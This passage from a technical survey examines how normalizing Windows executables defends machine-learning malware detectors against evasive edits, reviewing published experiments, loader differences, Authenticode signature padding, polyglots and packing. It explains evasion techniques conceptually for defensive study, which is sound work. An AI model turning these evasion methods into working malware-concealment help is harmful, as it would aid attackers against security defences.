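Debugging data helps programmers find errors. It can include function names and the path to a file on the developer's computer that contains further details. The program runs without this data, so the normalizer removes it.

The defender has to decide field by field whether to rewrite a header value, as Handley and colleagues did for network packets. The Windows loader needs the number of sections and the program's total size in memory, although Abusnaina and colleagues list both among the header values that don't contribute to what a program does. If the number of sections is too low, for example, Windows won't load the last one. Nobody runs the normalized copy, so a wrong value there can't break the program, but it could give the same normal form to two files that Windows treats differently.

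Of the four steps, this one removes the most useful evidence. Build times and linker versions connect files made with the same tools, some packers leave recognizable section names, and debugging data sometimes contains folder names from the author's computer. An attacker can falsify all of this evidence, but many don't, and a detector that receives only normalized files can't use it to catch them.

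### Rebuilding the layout

The normalizer then writes a new file instead of patching the old one. The standard DOS header and stub come first, followed by the PE header, the section table and the sections in order of their memory addresses. Each section starts at the next multiple of a fixed alignment, such as 512 bytes, and the normalizer records the new positions in the section table.

Rebuilding the file undoes extended DOS headers and shifted sections. If an attacker extends the header of Mertens's file by 4,096 bytes and opens a further gap of 1,024 bytes before the first section, the .text section starts at byte 5,632 instead of 512. Rebuilding removes both gaps, so .text returns to byte 512 with its contents unchanged. The code also falls into the same MalConv windows as before the attack.

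A rebuild can't remove a section that the attacker has added. Each section needs a 40-byte entry in the section table, according to *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), and the attacker may have to move the rest of the file to make room for that entry. The normalizer reverses the move but keeps the entry and the section.

Normalization can't standardize the layout in memory either. Abuadbba and colleagues found the same sections at very different memory addresses from file to file. Code refers to data and other code by address, so moving a section would mean correcting every such reference, and a PE file lists only some of them. Leaving these addresses out of the detector's features is easier.

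The normalizer has to rewrite the headers after it removes appended data and clears gaps. Most header pointers use memory addresses, which stay valid, but those to certificates and debugging data use file offsets. If the normalizer left these offsets unchanged, they would point to the wrong bytes.

The rebuild destroys only the odd layout, which can be a sign of tampering. But a badly rebuilt file may be unreadable. Elkind used LIEF, a software library for editing programs, to add sections and imports to files, and LIEF then couldn't read some of the results. EMBER's feature extraction, which relies on LIEF, also failed. A normalizer should therefore check that its output can be read and that normalizing it again changes nothing. A file that fails either check should be examined another way, because passing it as harmless would give attackers a reason to make files that the normalizer can't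 handle.

### Retraining on normalized files

Like the virus scanners that Christodorescu and colleagues tested on unpacked files, a detector trained on raw files may not recognize normalized ones. It might even flag all of them if the only training files with a blank build time and no debugging data were malware whose authors had removed both. The defender therefore has to retrain the model on normalized files and set a new alarm threshold using normalized harmless files.

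Elkind tried training without any removal. In a 2019 contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, William Fleshman had achieved a 100% evasion rate by adding text to malicious files. Elkind made a twin x′ of each training file x by appending random text, and trained a neural network on EMBER's features to minimize

classification error + λ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

where h(x) is the network's internal representation of a file and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when the network represents both files identically, so training pushes it to ignore the appended text. Values of λ around 0.01 or 0.001 worked well, while larger ones made the detector worse.

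The resulting networks were consistently harder to evade with random text than one trained without the penalty. They could still be evaded, because the penalty makes the two representations similar but not equal. Cutting off the overlay makes the files themselves identical, but Elkind's method lets the detector keep using the overlay's features. He also expected it to extend to edits that a normalizer can't undo, such as unused sections, but the problem with LIEF kept him from testing this.

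### A test of three steps and four edits

Abusnaina and colleagues measured the protection normalization gives and its downsides. They removed the overlay, stripped the headers and debugging data, and filled the gaps with zeros. They did not rebuild the layout or test extended headers and shifted sections, so the only support for rebuilding the layout comes from the file format itself.

The researchers used 9,000 malicious files from VirusShare, a collection of malware samples, and 8,817 harmless files from standard installations of five versions of Windows, from XP to 10. The malicious files first appeared between 2017 and 2020. When malicious files of the same family had the same EMBER features, the researchers kept only the earliest. They trained on 6,000 harmless files and the 6,000 malicious ones from 2017 to 2019, then tested on the 3,000 malicious files from 2020 and the remaining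 2,817 harmless ones. Newer malware and the removal of near-duplicates make this a hard test. A model with EMBER's features caught 54.46% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 98.2% in Anderson and Roth's tests.

The researchers made four altered versions of each malicious test file and left the harmless files alone:

- They stripped the headers and debugging data, which is the same operation as their second normalization step.
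- They appended bytes copied from Windows system files.
- They replaced the unused bytes between sections with random ones.
- They injected sections from Windows system files until the program had ten sections.

The researchers did not tailor any of these edits to a detector. They had in mind malware that alters itself as it spreads between computers, without access to the model it has to evade.

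They compared five models. The first used EMBER's features, and the second used only those that can't decrease when somebody adds content. The third turned each file into a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte, and classified it with an image-recognition network. The fourth was MalConv, and the fifth was their own graph model. They trained each model separately on raw files, on files after each step alone, and on files after all three steps. The table gives the percentage of malware detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

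| Model and steps | Unmodified | Headers stripped | Bytes appended | Random filler | Sections injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, none | 54.46 | 7.30 | 2.37 | 52.92 | 30.73 |
| EMBER, overlay removed | 50.63 | 6.50 | 50.63 | 46.78 | 39.00 |
| EMBER, all three | 24.53 | 24.53 | 24.53 | 5.70 | 17.46 |
| EMBER without decreasing features, none | 33.70 | 29.03 | 33.70 | 33.68 | 17.77 |
| EMBER without decreasing features, all three | 27.87 | 27.87 | 27.87 | 27.87 | 26.74 |
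| Picture model, none | 52.17 | 46.53 | 0.80 | 52.32 | 31.63 |
| Picture model, all three | 45.46 | 45.46 | 45.46 | 45.46 | 42.12 |
| MalConv, none | 46.93 | 27.37 | 47.90 | 46.62 | 31.19 |
| MalConv, all three | 40.75 | 40.75 | 40.75 | 40.75 | 31.51 |
| Graph model, none | 50.50 | 48.59 | 50.50 | 50.20 | 48.93 |
| Graph model, all three | 51.74 | 51.74 | 51.74 | 51.74 | 51.33 |

Appending bytes reduced the EMBER model's detection rate from 54.46% to 2.37%. Removing the overlay raised it to 50.63%. Unmodified malware is detected at the same rate after this step, because the normalized files are the same. The step therefore lowers detection by less than 4 points when no malware is modified and raises it by 48 points when all of it has appended bytes.

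Stripping the headers lowers detection much more. Used alone, it reduced the EMBER model's detection of unmodified malware to 33.20%, although it did make stripped and unstripped malware look alike. All three steps together reduced detection to 24.53%. The researchers describe the overall loss as slight, which fits their figures for the area under the curve, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. That fell only from 91.15% to 87.82%. But this measure averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a large share of harmless files. At a threshold that an operator might use, the three steps removed more than half of the EMBER model's detections.

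The other models lost much less. The three steps cost MalConv and the picture model 6 to 7 points each, and the graph model gained about a point. Even without normalization, MalConv did slightly better when the researchers appended bytes. Earlier attacks that worked against it chose each byte to fool the network, while these bytes were ordinary content from other files.

### Doubts about the EMBER figures

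Two results in the random-filler test can't be right. Once the normalizer has set the gaps to zero, a file with random filler is identical to the original, so a detector must give both the same score. The other four models behave this way, but after all three steps the EMBER model detected 24.53% of unmodified malware and 5.70% of malware with random filler. After the gap-clearing step alone, the figures were 52.98% and 50.88%.

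If gap-clearing had missed some of the random bytes, MalConv should have been affected too, because its input is the file's raw bytes, but its rate stayed at 40.75%. The more likely cause is a mistake in evaluating the EMBER model or copying its results. The 24.53% is probably correct because it appears for three versions of the malware, and the 5.70% should not count as evidence that random filler defeats normalization.

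The harmless files are a more serious problem because they all come from Windows itself. Microsoft builds these files with similar tools and gives them similar headers, so a model can do well by learning to recognize Microsoft programs. Stripping the headers removes that shortcut, so it may reduce measured performance more than it would with harmless programs from many developers. The effect of the appended bytes may also be exaggerated, since they came from the same kind of file that the models had learned to classify as harmless.

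A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained the models to tell downloaders from spyware, without any harmless files. The three steps lowered the EMBER model's F1 score, which combines missed files and false alarms, only from 88.24% to 87.73%. The information the steps remove was therefore important for separating malware from Windows files but not for separating one kind of malware from another.

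The harmless files also make the false-positive rate hard to interpret. A 1% rate on 2,817 files is about 28 false alarms, so a few unusual files could move the threshold noticeably. A rate measured on Microsoft's files doesn't show how often the detector would flag a small company's installer after the normalizer has removed its overlay.

### Commercial engines that could not retrain

The researchers also submitted the files to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of five commercial engines: Avast, Arcabit, McAfee, BitDefender and Malwarebytes. They numbered the engines in random order because the terms of use forbid direct comparisons. None of the engines had been retrained on normalized files.

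| Engine | Unmodified, raw | Unmodified, normalized | Bytes appended, raw | Sections injected, raw | Sections injected, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.38 | 31.58 | 17.33 | 15.06 | 14.45 |
| 2 | 89.32 | 83.68 | 75.66 | 69.01 | 76.70 |
| 3 | 73.19 | 75.21 | 63.30 | 14.26 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 73.15 | 78.92 | 59.56 | 48.06 | 48.19 |
| 5 | 82.22 | 92.61 | 69.20 | 60.93 | 58.91 |

Four of the five engines caught more unmodified malware after normalization, and engine 5 improved from 82.22% to 92.61%. Abusnaina and colleagues think this is because some of the malware already contained material that misled the engines. Appending bytes lowered detection by all five engines, and normalization fully reversed this. *Studying the Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection Models* (Abusnaina, 2022) describes a similar pattern in earlier work on malware for internet-connected devices,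 where stripping files did not noticeably reduce detection by commercial engines and sometimes raised it, while simple padding could reduce it sharply.

The improvement could have other causes, such as newer antivirus engines. VirusTotal stores its results and looks up submitted files by hash, and in one case in Abusnaina's dissertation, adding a single byte to Windows malware triggered a new analysis. If the figures for the original files came from stored results, the normalized copies may have been scanned by more recent engines. The study also reports only how much malware the engines caught. The engines had flagged none of the original harmless files, but some might flag a harmless program once it has lost its signature and debugging data.

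### Injected sections and the graph model

Normalization did little to help the engines detect malware after Abusnaina and colleagues injected sections into it. Engine 5 caught 58.91% of these files after normalization, slightly less than before, and engine 3 caught about one in seven either way. The researchers say preprocessing can't remove the added sections because it can't identify them.

Attackers have good reason to add harmless content to their files. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* compares several attacks on recent files. GAMMA, which adds content copied from harmless programs, evaded both MalConv and a decision-tree model most often. In Abuadbba and colleagues' group of 10,295 spyware files, each program had between 10 and 50 sections, many of them nearly empty, and the same filler section often appeared about 15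 times in one file. These sections may serve only to change the file's hash and size, and empty sections are easier to deal with than sections full of harmless code, but they show that malware authors already add sections routinely.

Abusnaina and colleagues' graph model represents each section separately so that a new one can't dilute the others. After the three normalization steps, it computes three descriptions of each section: its short byte sequences, its histogram of byte values and its readable strings. Each description becomes a node in a graph, connected only to the other nodes from the same section. A neural network then passes information between connected nodes and turns the graph into a list of numbers. Decision trees combine this list with features of the whole file, such as its imports, to classify the file. The researchers also restricted training so that the model learns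 signs of malware but not signs of harmlessness, an idea it shares with monotonic models.

They state the property that the section features should have as

X′ = X ∪ P implies f(X′) = f(X) ∪ f(P)

where X is the original program, P is the added content and f computes the features. Adding a section should add new features and leave the old ones as they were. In a histogram of the whole file, by contrast, every added byte changes the proportions.

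The graph model detected 51.33% of the malware with injected sections, compared with 51.74% of the unmodified malware. The EMBER model with all three steps detected 17.46%. On unmodified malware, the graph model came within 3 points of the EMBER model trained on raw files, so it gives up little performance for its robustness. The 88.19% that the researchers report for its performance under attack is the area under the curve. At a 1% false-positive rate, the graph model misses almost half of the malware.

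The formula covers edits that add a section. An attacker could also enlarge an existing section or split one in two, but the study tested neither. The whole-file features include a histogram, which appended bytes should change. Yet the graph model's results are identical with and without appended bytes, even when the normalizer doesn't remove the overlay. Perhaps the feature extraction ignores the overlay.

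### How much malware must use an edit before normalization pays off

Suppose a share p of all malware uses a certain edit. Without normalization, a model detects a share d₀ of the unedited malware and a smaller share d₁ of the edited malware, so its overall detection rate is (1 − p) · d₀ + p · d₁. With normalization, it detects the same share d_N of both. Normalization catches more malware when p is larger than

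p* = (d₀ − d_N) / (d₀ − d₁)

The EMBER model detects 54.46% of unmodified malware and 2.37% of malware with appended bytes. If the appended data (the overlay) is removed from every file, the model detects 50.63% of both groups, so this step raises overall detection only when more than about 7% of malware has appended bytes. If gaps are also cleared and headers rewritten, the model detects 24.53%, and the threshold rises to about 57%. If 20% of malware had appended bytes, the model would catch 44.0% of all malware without normalization, 50.6% with the overlay removed, and 24.5% with all three steps.

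| Model | Steps | Edit | Break-even share of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Overlay removed | Bytes appended | 7% |
| EMBER | All three | Bytes appended | 57% |
| EMBER | Headers stripped | Headers stripped | 45% |
| Picture model | All three | Bytes appended | 13% |

The graph model has no break-even point because the steps do not reduce its performance. The break-even shares also depend on the false-positive rate. At a 3% false-positive rate, the EMBER model's break-even share falls from 7% to 5% for removing the overlay and from 57% to 45% for all three steps.

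These figures are rough. The 7% break-even share rests on a difference of under 4 points between two separately trained models, and if the true difference were twice as large, the share would be about 15%. The difference may well be larger or smaller for an operator whose users run many installers. Removing the overlay is still a good choice under most assumptions, because appending bytes is easy and did a lot of damage. Stripping the headers is harder to justify for a model that relies on them as heavily as this one.

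The calculation also treats p as fixed, but attackers decide what it is. If appending bytes gets malware past a widely used detector, more malware authors will do it. An attacker who knew the defence would pick the edit that works best against it. Of the four edits in the study, that would be appending bytes against the unprotected EMBER model (2.37% detected), stripping the headers if the normalizer only removes the overlay (6.50%), and injecting sections if it applies all three steps (17.46%, leaving aside the doubtful 5.70%). Judged by these worst cases, applying all three steps is the best of the three options for the EMBER model, even though it does worst on unmodified malware. For the graph model, the worst case after all three steps is 51.33%, so a defender who can change the model as well as the files gains more than one who only normalizes.

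## Keeping the normalizer's reading of a file the same as Windows's

A normalizer that cuts off the overlay and clears the gaps relies on its own reading of the headers. Stripping is safe only if the normalizer and the Windows loader treat the same bytes as unnecessary to the program.

They can disagree in two directions. If the normalizer keeps bytes that Windows ignores, the attacker still has a free region, and the detector is about as exposed as before. If the normalizer deletes bytes that the program uses, an attacker can put malicious code there, and the defence removes the evidence before the detector gets the file. To rule out the second error, a normalizer N has to satisfy

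N(x) = N(z) implies W(x) = W(z)

where W(x) is everything that happens when somebody opens x on Windows. This covers more than the loader's work, because some programs read their own file from disk and other parts of Windows may open it too.

### Installers and signed files

An installer is usually a small program followed by a compressed archive of the files it will copy to the computer. When it runs, it reads the archive from its own overlay. Self-extracting archives work the same way. If a normalizer removes the archive, only the small program remains, and it is nearly the same in every installer built with the same tool. The detector then has to give almost all those installers the same verdict, whether or not their archives contained malware.

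A defender can instead unpack the archive and classify the files in it. The free tool debloat, which mainly removes junk from oversized files, handles the unpacking for installers built with NSIS, a common installer-building system. According to its page on the Python Package Index, *debloat*, it extracts every file and the installation script, which helps an analyst work out which files may be malicious.

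This approach needs a parser for each installer format, and it makes false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and its errors are independent, an installer containing 50 harmless files has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The defender therefore has to calibrate the threshold on whole installers.

Windows programs also carry their digital signatures after the last section. The signatures use Microsoft's Authenticode format, which shows who published a file and whether anybody has changed it since. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the signature contains a hash of the content before it. The hash skips two parts of the headers, the four-byte checksum and the eight-byte entry that gives the signature's position and size. Changing other header fields, as a normalizer does when it resets the build time,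 breaks the signature. The defender therefore has to verify the signature on the original file and give the detector the result separately.

The presence of a signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study of antivirus products that failed to analyse malicious files carrying a signature copied from a harmless program. Many engines skipped signed files to save time.

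### Unverified data inside a signed file

A signature can't cover itself, so the hash also leaves out the area that holds it. That area contains a block in the standard PKCS #7 format, which holds the signature and the certificates. Windows checked this block and ignored anything after it, so somebody could add data there and Windows would still report the program's signature as valid. This weakness is catalogued as CVE-2013-3900.

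In 2009, security researcher Didier Stevens built a tool that could add data after a file's signature block without invalidating the signature. Stevens (2013) reported that some installers used the same trick, which presumably let their developers change an installer without signing it again. That December, Microsoft's *MS13-098 update to enhance the security of Authenticode* (2013) introduced a stricter check, which rejects a signature if anything other than zeros follows the block. Microsoft acknowledged that the check misses data hidden inside the block.

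The stricter check was due to become standard on 10 June 2014. Instead, Microsoft (2013) made it optional in an advisory revised on 29 July 2014, explaining in the accompanying bulletin that the impact on existing software could be high. It is still optional. NIST's *CVE-2013-3900 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, reproduces a later notice in which Microsoft repeats that it has no plans to enforce the check by default, although administrators can turn it on in every supported version of Windows 10 and 11. On 10 January 2022, more than eight years after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the weakness to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

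*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes one such case, involving a polyglot, which is a file that is valid in two formats. The attackers behind Batloader and Zloader, two similar pieces of malware that give intruders their first access to a computer, added an HTA file to the signature area of a signed Windows program. HTA files contain scripts that Windows runs with a separate program. The signed program stayed valid and was trusted more than an unsigned one, while the hidden script launched the rest of the attack.

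If a normalizer cut off the signature area, the detector would get a clean copy of a legitimate program and correctly find it harmless. The attack would still succeed, because the loader, which never uses the script, isn't the only part of Windows that can open the file. The polyglot paper also lists the DOS stub, the space after the section table, the padding after each section and the overlay as places for a second file, and a normalizer clears most of these too. The normalizer should check any bytes for other file types before discarding them, and send whatever it finds to a suitable scanner. It can also run Microsoft's stricter check on the original file. A failed check would be a reason to look more closely, but not proof of malware, since installers have used the trick as well.

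### Differences between Windows versions

Microsoft's description of the PE format lists conditions that a file should meet but often doesn't specify what happens if it doesn't. To find out, Nisi and colleagues decompiled the loaders of Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows 10 (version 1909) and translated their checks by hand into formal models. On average, a model has 269 statements, 78 of which are conditions that a file must meet to load.

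A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then compare two models. If S₁ and S₂ are the conditions of two loaders, any solution to

S₁ ∧ ¬S₂

is a file that the first loader accepts and the second rejects. If there is no solution, and the models are right, no such file exists. Trying out altered files can't establish that.

Mistakes in the models would undermine this, so the researchers tested whether Windows loaded the files the models accepted and refused the ones they rejected. They generated 172 files that only just met the conditions, and all of them ran on the relevant Windows version. They also collected 2,543 real programs from Chocolatey, a community collection of Windows software. The models predicted that 632 of them would not load on XP, 261 on Windows 7 and 86 on Windows 10, mostly because the programs required a newer version. These all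 failed to run, and all the others loaded.

The comparison turned up five differences in what the loaders accept:

| Property of the file | Windows XP | Windows 7 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred address in memory is zero | Loads | Rejects | Loads |
| The stated header size is below a minimum | Loads | Rejects | Rejects |
| Address corrections are meant for another type of processor | Loads | Loads | Rejects |
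| The first instruction lies within the headers | Loads | Rejects | Rejects |
| The stated size in memory ends before the section table does | Loads | Rejects | Loads |

The researchers call this list exhaustive for their models, but also write that their search procedure isn't guaranteed to find every difference. They did not examine Windows 11.

Windows versions also differ in what they place in memory. For some files, Windows 7 and 10 copy only as many bytes of the headers as the file declares, while XP copies up to 4 KB. Filler after the headers can reach memory on XP but not on the later versions, so bytes that are a free region on one computer may be readable by the program on another. The normalizer has to meet its requirement on every Windows version the detector protects.

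The models also help with deciding which header fields to reset. One pair of fields is documented as giving the operating system version a program requires. Nisi and colleagues found no check on these fields in any of the three loaders, so a normalizer can overwrite them. The loaders do check a similar pair, which gives the required version of the Windows subsystem, and its value can also turn on further checks in Windows 10.

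### Files that analysis tools map incorrectly

Nisi and colleagues then compared the loaders with three open-source tools that analysts use on malware: the antivirus program ClamAV, the pattern-matching tool yara and the reverse-engineering tool radare2. All three tools made the same mistake with section alignment, a header field that sets the spacing of sections in memory. It normally equals 4 KB, the size of a memory page. If it is smaller, all three versions of Windows ignore the section table and copy the whole file into memory as is, but the tools still used the table.

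A normalizer could easily make this mistake, with worse results, because it would treat everything after the last listed section as overlay and delete it, although Windows loads those bytes into memory and can run them. Clearing gaps or moving sections would be just as wrong. The normalizer has to check the section alignment first and treat files with a small value separately, such as by keeping every byte in place.

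ClamAV also rejected some headers that Windows accepts. For example, it allowed at most 96 sections, a limit that none of the three loaders enforces. ClamAV treats a file with a rejected header as not fully valid, doesn't report it as malware, and can't apply the signatures that depend on the PE format.

The researchers found these oddities in three of the 2,543 Chocolatey programs, and those three contained data but no code. They also searched new submissions to VirusTotal from 7 to 19 October 2020 and found 467 files with such oddities. Of these, 301 had a small section alignment and 77 had more than 96 sections. Many of the 77 had exactly 97, the smallest number that triggers the problem in ClamAV, so their authors probably chose it on purpose.

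At least 20 antivirus engines flagged about 73% of the 467 files, so the tricks did not hide most of them. The files were also rare. VirusTotal received about 3 million Windows programs a week, so 467 files in twelve days is roughly one in 11,000. But the search covered only oddities the researchers already knew about, and it left out the one involving address corrections because YARA can't check for it.

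### How 36 scanners misread modified files

Before Nisi and colleagues studied a few programs in depth, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) tested many from the outside in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*. They submitted modified files to VirusTotal and counted the results of the 36 scanners that stayed available throughout. They used five test viruses so simple that a scanner should detect them if it read the file properly. An attack counted as successful if the scanner detected the original but missed the modified file, and at least one target program still opened the modified file correctly.

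Some of the attacks made a file look like a different type, and others changed its metadata so that the scanner misread its structure. Neither kind changed the malicious code. The researchers found some attacks by hand and others with an automatic test, which took a clean file and increased one header field at a time by one. If the target program still accepted the file, the test made the same change to an infected file and submitted it to the scanners. This test alone exposed errors in 21 scanners. The researchers found 45 attacks in total, and each of the 36 scanners was vulnerable to both kinds.

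Windows programs caused fewer problems than archives. Changing fields in the DOS header misled at most two scanners, and disguising a PE file as another type misled four or five, depending on the disguise. But 35 of 36 scanners missed a virus in a TAR archive, a common format on Linux, after the researchers changed the stated length of the file before it. Most scanners trusted the wrong length and skipped past the start of the infected file because they ignored the checksum that protects the length. Ignoring it seems a sensible way to catch viruses in damaged archives, but a parser that accepts more files can still miss a virus that a stricter one finds. The standard extraction program noticed the wrong checksum, searched for the next file and extracted the virus.

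Scanners still have such problems. In March 2026, around 60 of 63 antivirus products missed malware in a ZIP file whose header falsely declared the contents uncompressed, according to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026). Ordinary programs couldn't open the file either, so an attacker would first need a special loader on the victim's computer. Learned components can fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested Magika, the model that Google uses to recognize file types and choose a detector. Changing a handful of bytes was enough to send common types of malware, such as Word and PDF files, to the wrong detector. A normalizer for PE files would not help if a PE file were misrouted before reaching it.

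Jana and Shmatikov argue that normalizing a file is no easier than parsing it, because a normalizer has to parse the file first. A detector on a mail server would have to copy the behaviour, including the bugs, of every program that might open an attachment. This argument is strong for archives and documents, which people open with many different programs. Far fewer programs read PE files. They are mainly the few Windows versions in use, and researchers have managed to imitate them closely. *Pinky* (2023) describes a tool for running malware in an emulator, with a PE loader modelled on the Windows kernel. The loader handled every irregular but working file that the developers had found in circulation, and passed all the tests in Corkami, a collection of unusual PE files.

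Windows runs the original file, not the normalized copy, so any difference between how Windows and the normalizer read the file remains. A defender could deliver the normalized copy instead, as traffic normalizers do with packets, but that would break digital signatures and any installer whose archive the normalizer removed.

### Inflated files and the debloat tool

Some attackers avoid the parser by making the file too big to scan. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists this as technique T1027.001, binary padding. In *Quick Tip For Artificially Inflated PE Files*, Stevens (2023) examined a program inflated to 1 GB with a 953 MB overlay of zeros. He warns against deleting every zero at the end of the file, because the last section usually ends in zeros that belong to the program. Cutting the file at the end of the last section removes the overlay and keeps those zeros.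 This requires only the headers, so a normalizer can shorten the file without reading the junk.

Junk can also be placed outside the overlay. The PyPI documentation of debloat describes files with 100 to 800 MB of junk, where an older version, PyPI's *Debloat*, gave 300 to 800 MB. According to the documentation, the tool handles the ten most common methods of adding junk. The current version covers junk appended to signed programs, appended to packed programs, placed in the resource section of signed files, placed in other sections, and added as extra files inside an NSIS installer. The screenshots for the first four cases all date from 11 February 2023, so attackers were putting junk in resources and other sections by then, but the screenshots don't show that they moved from one place to the next over time.

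Junk inside a section is harder to remove than an overlay because the section table lists it like any other content, so a tool has to recognize it by its bytes. According to its documentation, debloat has trouble when the junk is too random to show a pattern, which is usually the case in files that don't compress well. For such files it offers a last resort that deletes the entire overlay. Earlier versions could accidentally remove too much of the program even without this option. The developer claims a success rate of 97.8% but doesn't describe the files it was measured on.

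Attackers who inflate files have a reason to use repetitive junk, because someone has to download the program. Hundreds of megabytes of zeros compress to almost nothing in an archive, while random bytes don't compress at all. The repetition also makes the junk easy to recognize. This doesn't help against edits that target a learned detector, which may need only a few kilobytes of varied content and so add little to a download.

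Government analysts in Canada, Poland and Australia have adopted debloat. The documentation for the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Azul Plugin Debloat* shows it removing 46.7 KB from a program's resources and leaving about 227 KB, so the tool also cuts content from files that were already small enough to scan. Programs use their resources, so an automatic normalizer that makes such cuts could delete something important. The normalizer should keep the removed bytes and scan them separately, as with data from a signature area.

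### Files that the normalizer cannot process

The normalizer will still be unable to read some files and will read others differently from Windows. The operator has to decide in advance whether to block these files, pass them or send them for deeper analysis.

How many harmless files an operator blocks depends on what counts as unreadable. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of PE files in circulation depart from the format's description in some way. Blocking all of those would make the detector unusable, but most departures don't change how programs read the file. A rule that blocked only files with the oddities Nisi and colleagues identified would have stopped three of their 2,543 harmless programs, or 0.12%.

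Even that would wrongly block about 1,200 files a day for an operator who scans a million harmless ones, more than the 1,000 that a detector set to a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag. The three files contained only data, and Windows loads such files under looser rules, so the operator could exempt them. No other file in the sample would then be blocked, although a sample of this size is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%. Software from a public collection is also probably more regular than the programs that many companies write for themselves.

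Passing files the normalizer can't read does no harm until someone exploits it, but it gives attackers a reusable transformation, because an oddity that stops the normalizer works on any malware. The files with exactly 97 sections suggest that malware authors look for such oddities.

Files that no Windows version can load are a partial exception, because they can't run as programs. Nisi and colleagues suggest checking files against the loader models and discarding the unloadable ones before they waste time in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files. But the operator has to check every Windows version in use, since a file that fails on one may run on another. A broken program may also contain a script or archive that another program can open.

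Deeper analysis usually means running the file in a sandbox, which takes time and computing power, and some malware behaves differently when it detects one. The sandbox must also match the computers it protects. Most services run each file on a single version of Windows, often an outdated one, so a program that loads only on Windows 10 could appear not to work on Windows 7. The loader models can identify a suitable version beforehand.

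Files that Windows would load but the normalizer can't handle are best sent for deeper analysis, as long as they stay rare. At the rate that Nisi and colleagues found on VirusTotal, a million files a day would include about 90 of them, which a sandbox can analyze while the operator holds them back. An attacker could fill the queue by sending thousands of odd files. The operator would then again have to choose between blocking the files and passing them, and blocking would be safer because the queue would contain few harmless programs.

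## Unpacking compressed and encrypted programs

Packing is probably the most common reusable transformation. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine, called a stub, that restores it in memory when the file is run. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani et al. (2020) report that about 75% of the malware an antivirus company collected from its customers over three years was packed, which they consider a lower bound. *WaveAtlas* (2015) cites an earlier analysis in which more than 95% of 100,000 samples were packed, although 56% of those samples came from a single malware family.

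Stripping can't undo packing because the unpacking stub needs the packed bytes at run time. If a normalizer deleted them, only the stub would remain, and files from the same packer would look almost alike, as installers do without their archives. Some packers keep the packed program in the overlay, which the normalizer usually cuts off. The normalizer therefore has to unpack a file before stripping it.

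Packing is a reversible edit, since the stub itself reverses it. A program and its packed versions belong to the same equivalence group, and the obvious normal form is that of the unpacked program. If P is a packer, U the unpacking step and S the stripping and rewriting that follows, the defender wants

S(U(P(x))) = S(x)

for every program x. A defender who owns the packer can test this by comparing the two sides byte by byte.

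### What a static detector learns from packed files

Aghakhani and colleagues examined whether a static detector can judge packed files as they are, which would make unpacking unnecessary. They collected 50,724 Windows programs in circulation in 2017, of which 33,681 were packed and malicious, 12,647 were packed and harmless, and 4,396 were unpacked and harmless. They then packed these programs with nine commercial or free packers and one of their own, producing 341,444 files, about 95% of which behaved like the originals. They described each file with 56,543 features, such as header fields, imports, strings and short byte sequences, and trained random forests on them. Other models, including MalConv, gave similar results.

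| Training files | Test files | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Same kinds of file | 2.64% | 3.82% |
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Packed harmless | 23.40% | – |
| One packer, harmless and malicious | Same packer | 3.54–9.93% | 2.70–8.85% |
| Eight packers, harmless and malicious | The ninth packer | 5.16–83.06% | 2.02–4.53% |
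| Nine packers, harmless and malicious | Packed files in circulation | 7.27% | 41.84% |

A model that has seen packing only in malware treats packing as a sign of malware. A more extreme version of this experiment used four packers for the harmless training files and the other five for the malicious ones, then swapped the packers for testing. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below chance, because the model had learned to recognize packers.

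Models trained on harmless and malicious files from the same packer did surprisingly well, because most packers leave some of the original file readable. UPX, a free and widely used packer, keeps one imported function from each library that the program uses. Many packers also leave the headers of archives in a program's resources, and in this collection 6,717 harmless programs had such headers, compared with 1,269 malicious ones. This information helps separate the two groups without showing what any program does. The models do worse on unfamiliar packers. Malware authors often write their own, which probably explains why the model missed 41.84% of the packed malware in circulation.

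The researchers' own packer encrypts the whole program, stores it in the overlay, and at run time decrypts it and starts it as a new process. A random forest trained and tested on such files classified 72.67% of them correctly, mainly because the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger and encryption does not hide file size. After the researchers removed file size and entropy and chose the remaining features from a balanced set of these files, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. More training data cannot improve on that, because the file contains no readable trace of the original program.

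The leftover information is also easy to mask. Adding byte sequences and strings common in harmless programs let 2,483 of 2,494 malicious files evade a carefully balanced model that had previously detected them. Each file received about 34 additions on average.

### Identifying the packer

Identifying the packer lets a normalizer choose the unpacking method that takes the least computation. Signature tools look for byte patterns that a known packer leaves, often in the stub. They are fast and rarely wrong when they find a match, but they miss new and modified packers. Aghakhani and colleagues put the miss rate of PEiD, a popular older tool, at about 30%.

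Other tools look for any packed data, whatever produced it, by measuring entropy. If p_v is the share of bytes with the value v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_v · log₂ p_v

where the sum covers all 256 byte values. It is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all values are equally common. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8, while ordinary code and text are well below it. Many tools use a threshold of 7.0, but Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) found others that use 6.5 or 7.4. They argue in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* that these choices rest on experience more than on systematic testing.

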